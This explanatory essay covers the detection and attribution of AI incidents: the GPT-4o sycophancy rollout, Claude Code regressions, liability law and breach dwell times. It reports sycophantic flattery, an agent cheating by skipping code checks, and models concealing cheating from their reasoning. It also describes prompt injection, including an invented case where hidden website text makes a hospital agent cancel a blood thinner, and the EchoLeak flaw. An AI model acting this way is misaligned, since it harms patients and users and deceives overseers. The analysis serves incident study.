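Engineering practice is still partly to blame. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that the published test for the compiler fault only printed outputs. He saw no sign of unit tests, which routinely compare each part of a program with a known correct result. Such a test can catch a compiler error that drops the most probable token, regardless of what the product does with the token afterwards.

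### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike the changes in the Anthropic case, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was deliberate and meant as an improvement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

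Before launching a model, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to it, a practice it calls "vibe checks". Several of them reported that this model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

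The live comparison was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The same bias probably helped cause the fault, since the update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 2 May, eight days after the rollout began, OpenAI published its early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had probably combined to weaken the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

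Three days to detection is quick, even for ordinary software. The change was large and reached everyone within two days. But OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a user whose chatbot suddenly praised a terrible plan had no reason to suspect a new version. The puzzling emails from ChatGPT users had reached OpenAI's leaders in March, a month before this update. They pointed to a slower problem that lasted much longer than the few days the company took to catch the sudden change.

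### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic had a similar episode the next spring with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it released a feature to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model continued without any record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company added an instruction to limit the text between actions to 25 words and the final answer to 100 words unless the task needed more.

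Each of the three changes affected different people at different times, and the symptoms varied widely, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal user complaints. It had announced the lower reasoning default in Claude Code itself, and when complaints continued, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed to that change, according to Fortune (2026). His explanation was correct but covered only one of the three causes.

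The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and the company's own daily use. It occurred only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments masked it when staff tried to reproduce it. Finding the cause took more than a week. The word limit had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only after they removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests.

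| Change | Start | Repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Less reasoning by default, Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Deletion bug, Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Word limit, Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These are a few cases that two companies chose to explain in public, so we can't estimate a typical delay from them. The two quick repairs were quick partly because GPT-4o's change was hard to miss and engineers were already looking for faults when the word limit was introduced. The 34 days for the reasoning default include time when Anthropic knew about the change and still thought it worthwhile.

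A harmless oddity at OpenAI took longer. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this with the usual bug, which shows up as a sudden fall in a test score and can be traced to a specific change. The habit began with an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training reward accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and later training spread it to other modes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as everything else. A simple count by personality would have exposed this concentration, but only once someone thought to count mentions of goblins. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026, about four months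 after GPT-5.1 came out.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Programmers have always dealt with faults that come and go. Two parts of a program may clash only when they run in a certain order, and the clash may vanish when someone attaches a debugging tool. Websites and phone apps also update constantly, often without notice. Most of the causes described above would be familiar to engineers at any large online service: a routing error, a bad server setting, a compiler bug, a deletion that repeats when it should happen once.

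Users' complaints are also an unreliable sign that a model has changed. According to The Decoder, many people accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied having changed it significantly. The Decoder also writes, in its report on the Claude Code case, that when people think a model has got worse, the cause is often in the surrounding tools or infrastructure.

A single failure proves less about a language model than about most conventional software. If a payroll program pays someone twice, it has a fault, and one payslip is enough to show it. A language model sometimes gives a bad answer when every component is working as designed, so to show that something has broken, an investigator has to establish that bad answers have become more common. Diffuse harm was slow to find because it raised the same kind of statistical question. Some older systems, such as search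 engines and spam filters, raise it too, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But the need for statistical evidence explains how an ordinary routing error could degrade Claude for a month, when the same error in a payment system would probably have caused failed payments and set off an alarm.

### How far the remedies go

Version pinning lets a customer that builds on a model keep using a fixed, dated version of it. In the hospital case, the software firm could have pinned the underlying model so that the AI company's April replacement didn't reach the nurses until the firm had tested it. Pinning wouldn't have helped with the firm's own missing line, and it doesn't usually freeze the routing or the software that runs the model. Anthropic's 2025 faults reached customers who connected to Claude directly, and pinning a version wouldn't have protected them. The 2026 changes didn't affect those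 customers, because all three were in Anthropic's own products. People who use a consumer app generally can't pin a version, and customers who can are protected only until the AI company retires that version.

Preserved weights solve more of the problem, provided the company also keeps the instructions, filters and software used with them. Exact reproduction is then feasible more often than discussions of nondeterminism suggest. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, recomputed runs of ordinary, unmodified software bit for bit by matching the hardware, software versions and batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes while a server is running, and recording it adds one number per step. Investigators often don't need an exact copy. To learn whether the old chatbot failed in 1% of answers, they need its weights and instructions and a few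 hundred fresh runs, and small rounding differences are unlikely to matter much.

Repeated sampling takes little compute when answers are short, and a company can do it before release as well as after an incident. It works for failures that occur once in a hundred or a thousand runs. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 300,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing it, and must also have thought of the right question. OpenAI had no launch test that scored GPT-4o's answers for sycophancy, so sampling more answers would not have produced a result on it.

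With a stored transcript, the firm doesn't have to repeat the failure to prove that it happened. But companies keep transcripts only for limited periods, and a transcript doesn't show how often the same thing happens to other people. If the firm also has the old weights, the transcript can replace hundreds of reruns. The firm can feed the model the recorded text up to the word before the dose and read off the probability of the wrong number. One computation would give the 1%. If the probability falls almost to zero when the firm repeats this with the instructions of 2 March, it has found the missing line. This works when the failure depends on a single word. When a harmful answer can be worded in a thousand ways, or an agent goes wrong gradually over several hours, the firm still has to rerun the model and count the failures.

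## The case that AI incidents are different: several parties share the cause

To rerun an agent's failure, an investigator needs the model, its instructions, its tools, the user's request, and every web page and file the agent read. Usually no single company has all of these, because they are spread among the several parties that contributed to the failure. The harm may have resulted from all of those parties' mistakes together or from only one. If this argument is right, AI incidents take longer to attribute even when everyone knows that something went wrong.

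### One cancelled prescription, six parties

In a second invented case, the hospital has replaced its chatbot with an agent that works directly in the prescribing system. One Friday a nurse types "Clear out Mr Hale's old prescriptions", meaning the expired ones. Mr Hale has taken a blood thinner for nine years. The agent looks up the drug and opens the website of a company that sells herbal supplements. The company has hidden an instruction there, in white letters on a white background, for AI systems to remove the drug from any patient's list. The agent cancels the prescription. Mr Hale's tablets run out, and five weeks after that Friday he has a stroke.

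Security engineers call the hidden sentence a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the hope that a model will read it and treat it as an instruction.

| Party | Contribution | Evidence it holds | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its model followed the hidden sentence | The text that went into and out of the model, for a limited time | The prescribing system and the patient |
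| Software firm | It built no filter for text from websites | Its instructions, code and change history | The model's training |
| Tool supplier | Its connector cancels prescriptions without asking for confirmation | The command and its time of arrival | Why the agent sent the command |
| Hospital | It let the agent cancel prescriptions as well as read them | The permission settings and the patient's file | The website and the model's reasoning |
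| Nurse | She wrote "old" instead of "expired" | What she typed and what she meant | What the agent did next |
| Supplement seller | It planted the sentence | Earlier versions of its website | Which agents obeyed, and who came to harm |

The tool supplier's log looks normal, because an authorised account sent a valid command. The hospital's file shows only that the agent cancelled the drug after a nurse had asked it to clear the list, so investigators suspect the nurse first. If the seller deletes the sentence, the only remaining copy may be in the logs of the AI company or the software firm, neither of which has heard of Mr Hale. Each organisation also has a reason to withhold its records, which might show that it is liable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from reporting in full.

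### The "but for" test

Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

If we set the seller aside and assume that the agent took "old" to mean "long-standing", the harm required a vague instruction, an over-broad permission and a model error together. If the nurse had written "expired", the agent would have left the blood thinner alone. If the hospital had let the agent only read the list, the agent could only have suggested a cancellation. If the model had interpreted "old" as a pharmacist would, the harm would not have happened either. All three causes pass the test, but the test doesn't rank them, so each party can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others.

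*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a similar case from 2024. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent that could run commands on his computers to connect to his desktop machine, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to change the system until the computer no longer worked. The open-ended permission, the unrequested changes and the lack of supervision all look like "but for" causes. However, Shlegeris had built the agent, set its permissions and typed the request himself, so he didn't need anyone else's records to see what had happened.

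In another version of the case, the seller's sentence is back, and the connector also has a bug that cancels the oldest prescription whenever an agent opens a patient's list. Either fault alone would have led to the blood thinner being cancelled, so removing only one would not have prevented it. Neither fault therefore passes the test, and on a literal reading nothing caused the cancellation. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination.

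Timestamps sometimes show what caused the incident. If the bug cancelled the drug at 9.02 and the agent opened the website at 9.03, the sentence on the website can't have caused the cancellation. But the first time is in the tool supplier's log and the second is in the software firm's, so someone has to compare the two.

Engineers can make the same mistake as the lawyers. If they remove one suspected factor at a time and rerun the agent, the blood thinner still disappears in every run, and they may wrongly rule out both faults. They have to remove both at once. With six suspected factors, there are 6 ways to remove one, 15 ways to remove two, and 64 combinations in all. Each combination needs enough reruns to reveal a failure that happens only sometimes.

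### Material contribution

In such cases, courts can instead ask whether an act made a material contribution to the harm, meaning one that was more than trivial. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a British foundry worker had developed lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from machines whose extraction system his employer had failed to maintain, and some came from a source for which the employer was not at fault. Nobody could show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from those machines. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway, because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. American courts have used a similar "substantial factor" test when two fires merged and burned down a property that either would have destroyed alone.

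By this standard, both the hidden sentence and the connector's bug count as causes of Mr Hale's stroke. The test avoids the absurd result, but it doesn't divide responsibility between the seller and the tool supplier, and courts differ on how far to extend it. It also brings more parties into the dispute, which may slow the last stage of attribution.

### What investigators need to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* breaks each of its three classes of cause down further:

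- System factors are training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- Contextual factors are the wording of the task, the tools and the information that the agent finds.
- Cognitive errors can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. The term describes visible flaws in an agent's output and doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

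In Mr Hale's case, the missing filter is a system factor. The nurse's wording, the permission and the hidden sentence are contextual factors. The agent's failure to tell a planted instruction from a genuine one is an error of understanding. The classes can overlap, and the paper recommends choosing the one most useful for finding a repair.

To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs from every component, including the model, the filters and the scaffolding. They also need the system's exact version and settings, a record of changes to it, and details of each tool, such as its permissions and its state before and after the agent used it. In the logs, the model's reasoning, responses and actions help with all three classes of cause, as do data such as timestamps and identifiers. The system's settings and access to the system also help with all three, but investigators need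 them mainly to reconstruct the incident.

Many of these records don't last. In 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Mr Hale had his stroke on day 35, when a log kept for 30 days would already be gone. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A hospital might well want such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy, but it would then depend on its own records and the software firm's.

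Public reports contain much less. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an incoming message could make Copilot reveal confidential data even if the user did nothing. They reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened, but according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* they leave out the details that would show how and why. Outsiders can't tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and followed them anyway. They also can't judge how good the fix was, because Microsoft hasn't published how the defences are designed.

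Editors who classify incidents from public reports have to allow for such gaps. One scheme that Paeth and colleagues describe separates known technical causes from those that are only potential or likely. At the time of their study, the scheme covered 188 of more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

An agent identifier could help connect the separate records. It is a label attached to an agent's requests so that recipients can see which system sent them and whom to ask about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed such labels. With an identifier in its log, the tool supplier could ask the software firm for the session in which the agent cancelled the blood thinner. But the identifier wouldn't explain why the agent acted, and an attacker will leave it out unless the services that agents use refuse requests without one.

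### Explanations that fit and explanations that pass a test

Suppose someone does collect all the records. The transcript shows that the agent read the hidden sentence and then cancelled the drug. The agent may have obeyed the sentence, but the transcript is equally consistent with the agent having misunderstood "old", in which case it would have cancelled the drug anyway. To find out which happened, the firm has to delete the sentence, keep everything else the same, and rerun the task many times. The table gives invented results for such a test.

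| Change to the original task | Runs in which the agent cancels the drug | Share of original failures that needed the factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | |
| Hidden sentence deleted | 2% | 95% |
| "Expired" instead of "old" | 24% | 37% |
| Permission to read only | 0% | 100% |

The last column is (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁, where r₁ is the failure rate in the original task and r₀ is the rate after the change. For the hidden sentence, this is (38 − 2) ÷ 38, or 95%. The formula assumes that the factor never prevents a failure.

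Civil courts generally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. In Mr Hale's case, the hidden sentence easily meets that standard, but the nurse's wording doesn't, even though more than a third of the cancellations depended on it. The three shares add up to 232% because most failures needed more than one factor, so they can't be used directly to divide the bill.

Some factors are much easier to test than others. Anthropic's engineers found the harmful word limit in Claude Code by removing instructions line by line, which required no new training. OpenAI's explanation that several changes had probably combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic is harder to check. Most of the suspected changes were in the training, so a full test would require training a version of the model for each combination of changes, or 16 versions for four changes.

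The nurse could ask the agent why it cancelled the drug, but its answer would be weak evidence. The model generates the explanation like any other text and has no separate record of the computation that led to the cancellation. If the transcript contains the word "old", "I understood this to mean long-standing prescriptions" is a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. If the AI company has updated the model since that Friday, the explanation comes from a different model than the one that cancelled the drug.

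The reasoning that many models write before they act is better evidence, because it exists before the action and can influence it. In one test, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also cites research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces the answer. Training can make it even less reliable, because a model penalised for writing about cheating can keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Investigators can therefore use the reasoning to decide what to test first, but they still have to run the test.

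### How European law eases the burden of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises product liability rules from 1985, spares an injured person some of this work. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Mr Hale would still have to prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. But once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the software firm to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

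In some situations the court must presume what Mr Hale would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the firm fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules against this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and Mr Hale shows that they are likely.

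The firm can rebut any of these presumptions. Its complaint that nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour would not necessarily help it, because the last presumption is meant for that kind of difficulty.

The directive also lets Mr Hale claim the full amount from either the software firm or the AI company if both are liable, and leave them to divide the cost. The firm can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the supplement seller. He could therefore be compensated before anyone had established how much the model, the missing filter and the connector each contributed to the harm. Someone would be held responsible sooner, but engineers would still need to find out what to repair.

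The rules have gaps, however. Mr Hale has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The court can order the firm to disclose only evidence the firm still has, and the directive has no specific rule for a log that a company erased on schedule. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for work. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

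The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the 1985 rules will still govern many AI products already in use. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

A claim against the hospital for its careless permission settings would fall under national law, because the hospital used the product but didn't make it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have lowered the requirements for evidence, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission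 withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well, which would matter for cases like the Hugging Face breach, where the agents came from an internal test.

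### Causation in the Raine case

American courts are already hearing disputes over causation in lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued in August 2025, and both sides rely on the same chat history. His parents point to what ChatGPT told him, while OpenAI replied in November that the full history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described serious risk factors from years before he first used it. The same filing lists misuse of ChatGPT among the possible causes, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports.

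California's standard jury instructions ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. They normally rule out conduct if the same harm would have happened without it, so the "but for" question still has to be answered. An engineer with the old model could estimate how often it would have given different answers, but no one can test what a person would have done after reading them, and no company's log contains that evidence.

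The case could also take a long time for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2026 a California Superior Court judge coordinated it with several similar suits and put them on hold (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is also unclear whether strict product liability applies to language models in the United States, because courts there have typically treated software as a service. The article predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

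Some claims involve a more direct physical link. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she used to reduce her life-sustaining medicine, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. If the chat history contains the schedule, doctors can compare it with the doses she took and judge whether they were dangerous. They would still have to consider whether she might have stopped the medicine anyway.

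### Air crashes and medical errors also have many causes

Air crash investigators often deal with causes shared among several parties. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had stalled the plane and failed to recover. French investigators reported on all of these, as well as on the pilots' training, without having to pick a single culprit. Aviation also has a standard scheme for classifying the human causes of an accident, from a pilot's slip to the airline's policies, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses it as a model.

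But the investigation into these shared causes was slow. Automatic messages from the plane pointed to the speed sensors within days, but investigators couldn't reconstruct in detail what the pilots had done until the flight recorders were recovered from the seabed in May 2011. The final report came out in July 2012, more than three years after the crash. Without the recorders, the investigators had been in much the same position as an AI investigator who has a few public statements and no transcript.

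Air-crash investigators usually have better evidence. The law requires airliners to carry recorders that survive a crash. A public agency can collect evidence from the airline, the manufacturer and the maintenance company, and its purpose under international rules is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Medical investigators can use autopsies and patient files, which hospitals keep for years. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body can compel people to provide information, and the law generally forbids it to disclose what they say, so staff have less reason to withhold information.

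Investigators of AI incidents have few equivalents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* found no dedicated, secure system for sharing full details of incidents and warned that regulators might lack the expertise to analyse them. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and demand information about safety practices from the companies that make them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In Mr Hale's case, the office could use that power to get the AI company's records, but an investigator would still need records from the software firm, the tool supplier and the hospital.

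AI investigators could find it easier to test whether a particular factor contributed to an incident. An engineer with the right records can run Mr Hale's agent a thousand times with the hidden sentence and a thousand times without it, whereas Flight 447 could be flown again with clear sensors only in a simulator. Shared causes are therefore a weaker reason to regard AI as different than they first appear. Much of the extra delay arises because nobody has the power to collect the records before companies delete them.

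## The case that AI incidents follow the course of ordinary security breaches

Computer security has also struggled with missing records and late discoveries. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates breaches for the affected organisations. Among the cases it handled in 2011, the median dwell time, meaning the time an intruder was in the network before anyone noticed, was 416 days. The median for 2025 was 14 days. On this view, the detection of AI incidents is roughly as developed today as the detection of network intrusions was in 2011. AI incidents go unnoticed because few organisations have learned to look for them, and the delay will fall as monitoring improves.

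### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades while people and institutions stayed in control. They expect companies to prevent AI accidents much as they prevent others, because unreliable products lose money, and they want regulation where that incentive is too weak.

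Several of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come from computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. A hospital that applied this principle strictly might have let Mr Hale's agent read his prescriptions but not cancel them. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend monitoring that alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

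The essay doesn't discuss how long incidents take to detect, and its comments on attribution are mixed. When a car crashes, tracing the harm to a faulty product is fairly straightforward. For social media it is "extremely hard", and researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have very long delays. They also note that transport safety standards took more than a century to develop, and that in the early decades of the car nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

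Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses computer security as a precedent. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was rough and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

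They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because some of its risks emerge without warning, even to its developers. If he is right, monitoring will mature more slowly, since engineers can't easily write an alarm for a fault they haven't anticipated. But security teams face unforeseen flaws too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now start exploiting a software flaw an average of seven days before its maker releases a fix.

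Many of the AI faults described so far also resemble those behind ordinary breaches. A dropped line of instructions, a routing error, a compiler fault and an over-broad permission are conventional mistakes, and conventional methods could have caught most of them. Officials have started to treat AI incidents as a kind of cybersecurity incident. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended revising federal cybersecurity incident playbooks to cover AI systems.

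The security firm Mandiant gives similar advice in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), telling organisations to include AI tools in their detection and response, learn what normal use looks like and watch for unusual prompts. The advice responds to cases such as QUIETVAULT, a program that searched infected computers for AI tools and used them to find passwords and access keys. This was an ordinary theft carried out partly with the victim's own AI software, and a team watching for stolen keys might have caught it without knowing anything about language models.

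### Fifteen years of dwell time

The yearly figures below come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). "Outsiders" includes police, security companies, business partners and attackers who reveal themselves. Mandiant gives no separate medians for the years before 2015.

| Year | Median dwell time, days | Share of victims who found the breach themselves | Median when they did, days | Median when outsiders told them, days |
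|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% | | |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% | | |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% | | |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% | | |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% | 9 | 13 |
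| 2024 | 11 | 43% | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% | 9 | 25 |

In 2011, almost no victims detected their own breaches. By 2016 just over half did, and the share was about the same in 2025, with no clear trend in between. Yet the median time to detection fell from 99 days in 2016 to 14 in 2025. For breaches that victims found themselves, it fell from 80 days to 9, and outside warnings also came sooner. Better monitoring would produce this pattern, but so would attackers who were easier to notice.

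Some intruders still stay for months. In 2025 the median stay was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs and earn money for their government. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days largely to these two groups. But the share of intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 32% in 2018 to 13.4% in 2024 and 11.6% in 2025.

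A median also doesn't show how long the worst cases last. SecurityWeek reported that in 2013, when the median was 229 days, Mandiant found one intruder who had gone undetected for six years and three months.

### What moves the median

Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that were detected and that Mandiant then investigated, so they leave out undiscovered intruders and breaches that organisations handled themselves. The choice of cases makes a large difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* reports that Trustwave, another security firm, found a median of 80.5 days for 2015 and 49 for 2016, about half Mandiant's medians of 146 and 99. Trustwave also found that, although detection had become faster, the time from intrusion to containment had barely changed.

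The start date is also uncertain. Investigators count from the earliest evidence of the intruder they can find, but earlier evidence may have disappeared. BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives spies access to network equipment, went undetected for 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. Mandiant says these victims could not establish how the intruder got in. If the first traces are also gone, the calculated dwell time is shorter than the real one.

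The mix of attacks can change the median even if nobody gets better at detecting them. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and must then contact the victim to demand payment. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, 44% of victims learned of the breach from the attacker.

Suppose that quiet intrusions are discovered at a steady rate over 100 days, while ransomware attackers always announce themselves within 5 days. The median dwell time is 50 days with no ransomware, 37.5 days if ransomware makes up 20% of cases, and about 17 days if it makes up 40%, even though the quiet intruders are equally hard to find in all three cases.

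Something like this happened in 2023, when Mandiant's median fell from 16 days to 10. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) attributes the improvement mainly to ransomware, which grew from 18% to 23% of cases. Ransomware attackers also revealed themselves sooner, after a median of 5 days instead of 9. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) says detection improved because "the attacker helped a bit more".

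In the cases covered by Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024), the median time from break-in to data theft also fell, from nine days in 2021 to two in 2023. A company that found an intruder on day 10 in 2023 was quicker than most victims a few years earlier, but its data had probably already been stolen.

Ransomware can't explain the whole decline, however. In 2025 it accounted for 13% of Mandiant's cases. Victims or outsiders detected 40.5% of the other intrusions within a week, compared with 41.5% of all intrusions that year and 15% of all intrusions in 2018. Attackers also announced themselves in 10% of the cases without ransomware, usually to demand money for stolen data. Even if all those announcements came within the first week, someone other than the attacker still detected about 30% of the intrusions without ransomware in that time, twice the 2018 share. Monitoring has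 probably improved a good deal, unless Mandiant's clients or the other kinds of attack changed greatly over the same years.

Comparisons between single years are less reliable. When an outside organisation warned the victim, the median was 26 days in both 2024 and 2025, although the table shows outside warnings slowing from 11 days to 25. The 11 days apparently combine the 26-day figure for 2024 with the 5 days for cases where the attacker warned the victim, which Kutscher (2025) reported separately in *M-Trends 2025*.

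### Finding a breach and naming the intruder

Finding out who an intruder was can take much longer than noticing the intrusion, and no comparable yearly series exists for that delay.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a problem that forensic evidence either solves or doesn't. They divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators work out how the intrusion was done. At the operational level, they ask what the attacker was trying to do and what skills and resources it took. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Technical evidence matters most at the tactical level, while the strategic level also depends on intelligence and political judgement. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that a government that invests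 more skill, time and political will gets better answers.

The breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how far apart detection and attribution can be.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2017 | Intruders enter through a known flaw that Equifax had not patched | 0 |
| 29 July 2017 | Equifax notices suspicious traffic | 77 |
| 7 September 2017 | Equifax tells the public | 117 |
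| 10 February 2020 | The US Justice Department announces charges against four members of China's military | 1,003 |

Detection took 77 days, and the public naming of suspects took another 926. China denied involvement. Detection was delayed by a mundane lapse, an expired security certificate on the device Equifax used to inspect encrypted traffic, which had stopped working properly. Staff renewed the certificate on 29 July and saw the suspicious traffic the same day. By mid-September the company had also publicly identified the flaw that had let the intruders in, answering the tactical question years before the strategic one.

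The date of the charges is only an upper limit on the attribution delay, because prosecutors may have known who was responsible earlier. Governments choose when to accuse another state in public, a choice Egloff examines in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. Egloff finds that states have become better at attribution and have traced much of the significant activity, though the work remains "tedious".

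Private investigators often leave open the question of who was responsible. When Google's analysts can't confidently link an intrusion to a known group, they give the intruder a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". Of the 288 groups Mandiant encountered in its 2025 investigations, 205 were new to it. One older group, UNC2465, has been active since at least April 2019 but still had a number instead of a name in the 2026 report, even though analysts knew which malware it used, how it tricked people into installing it and which kinds of ransomware it had spread. Even naming a group may not establish who is responsible, because a government can hide its role by using criminals or contractors, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses.

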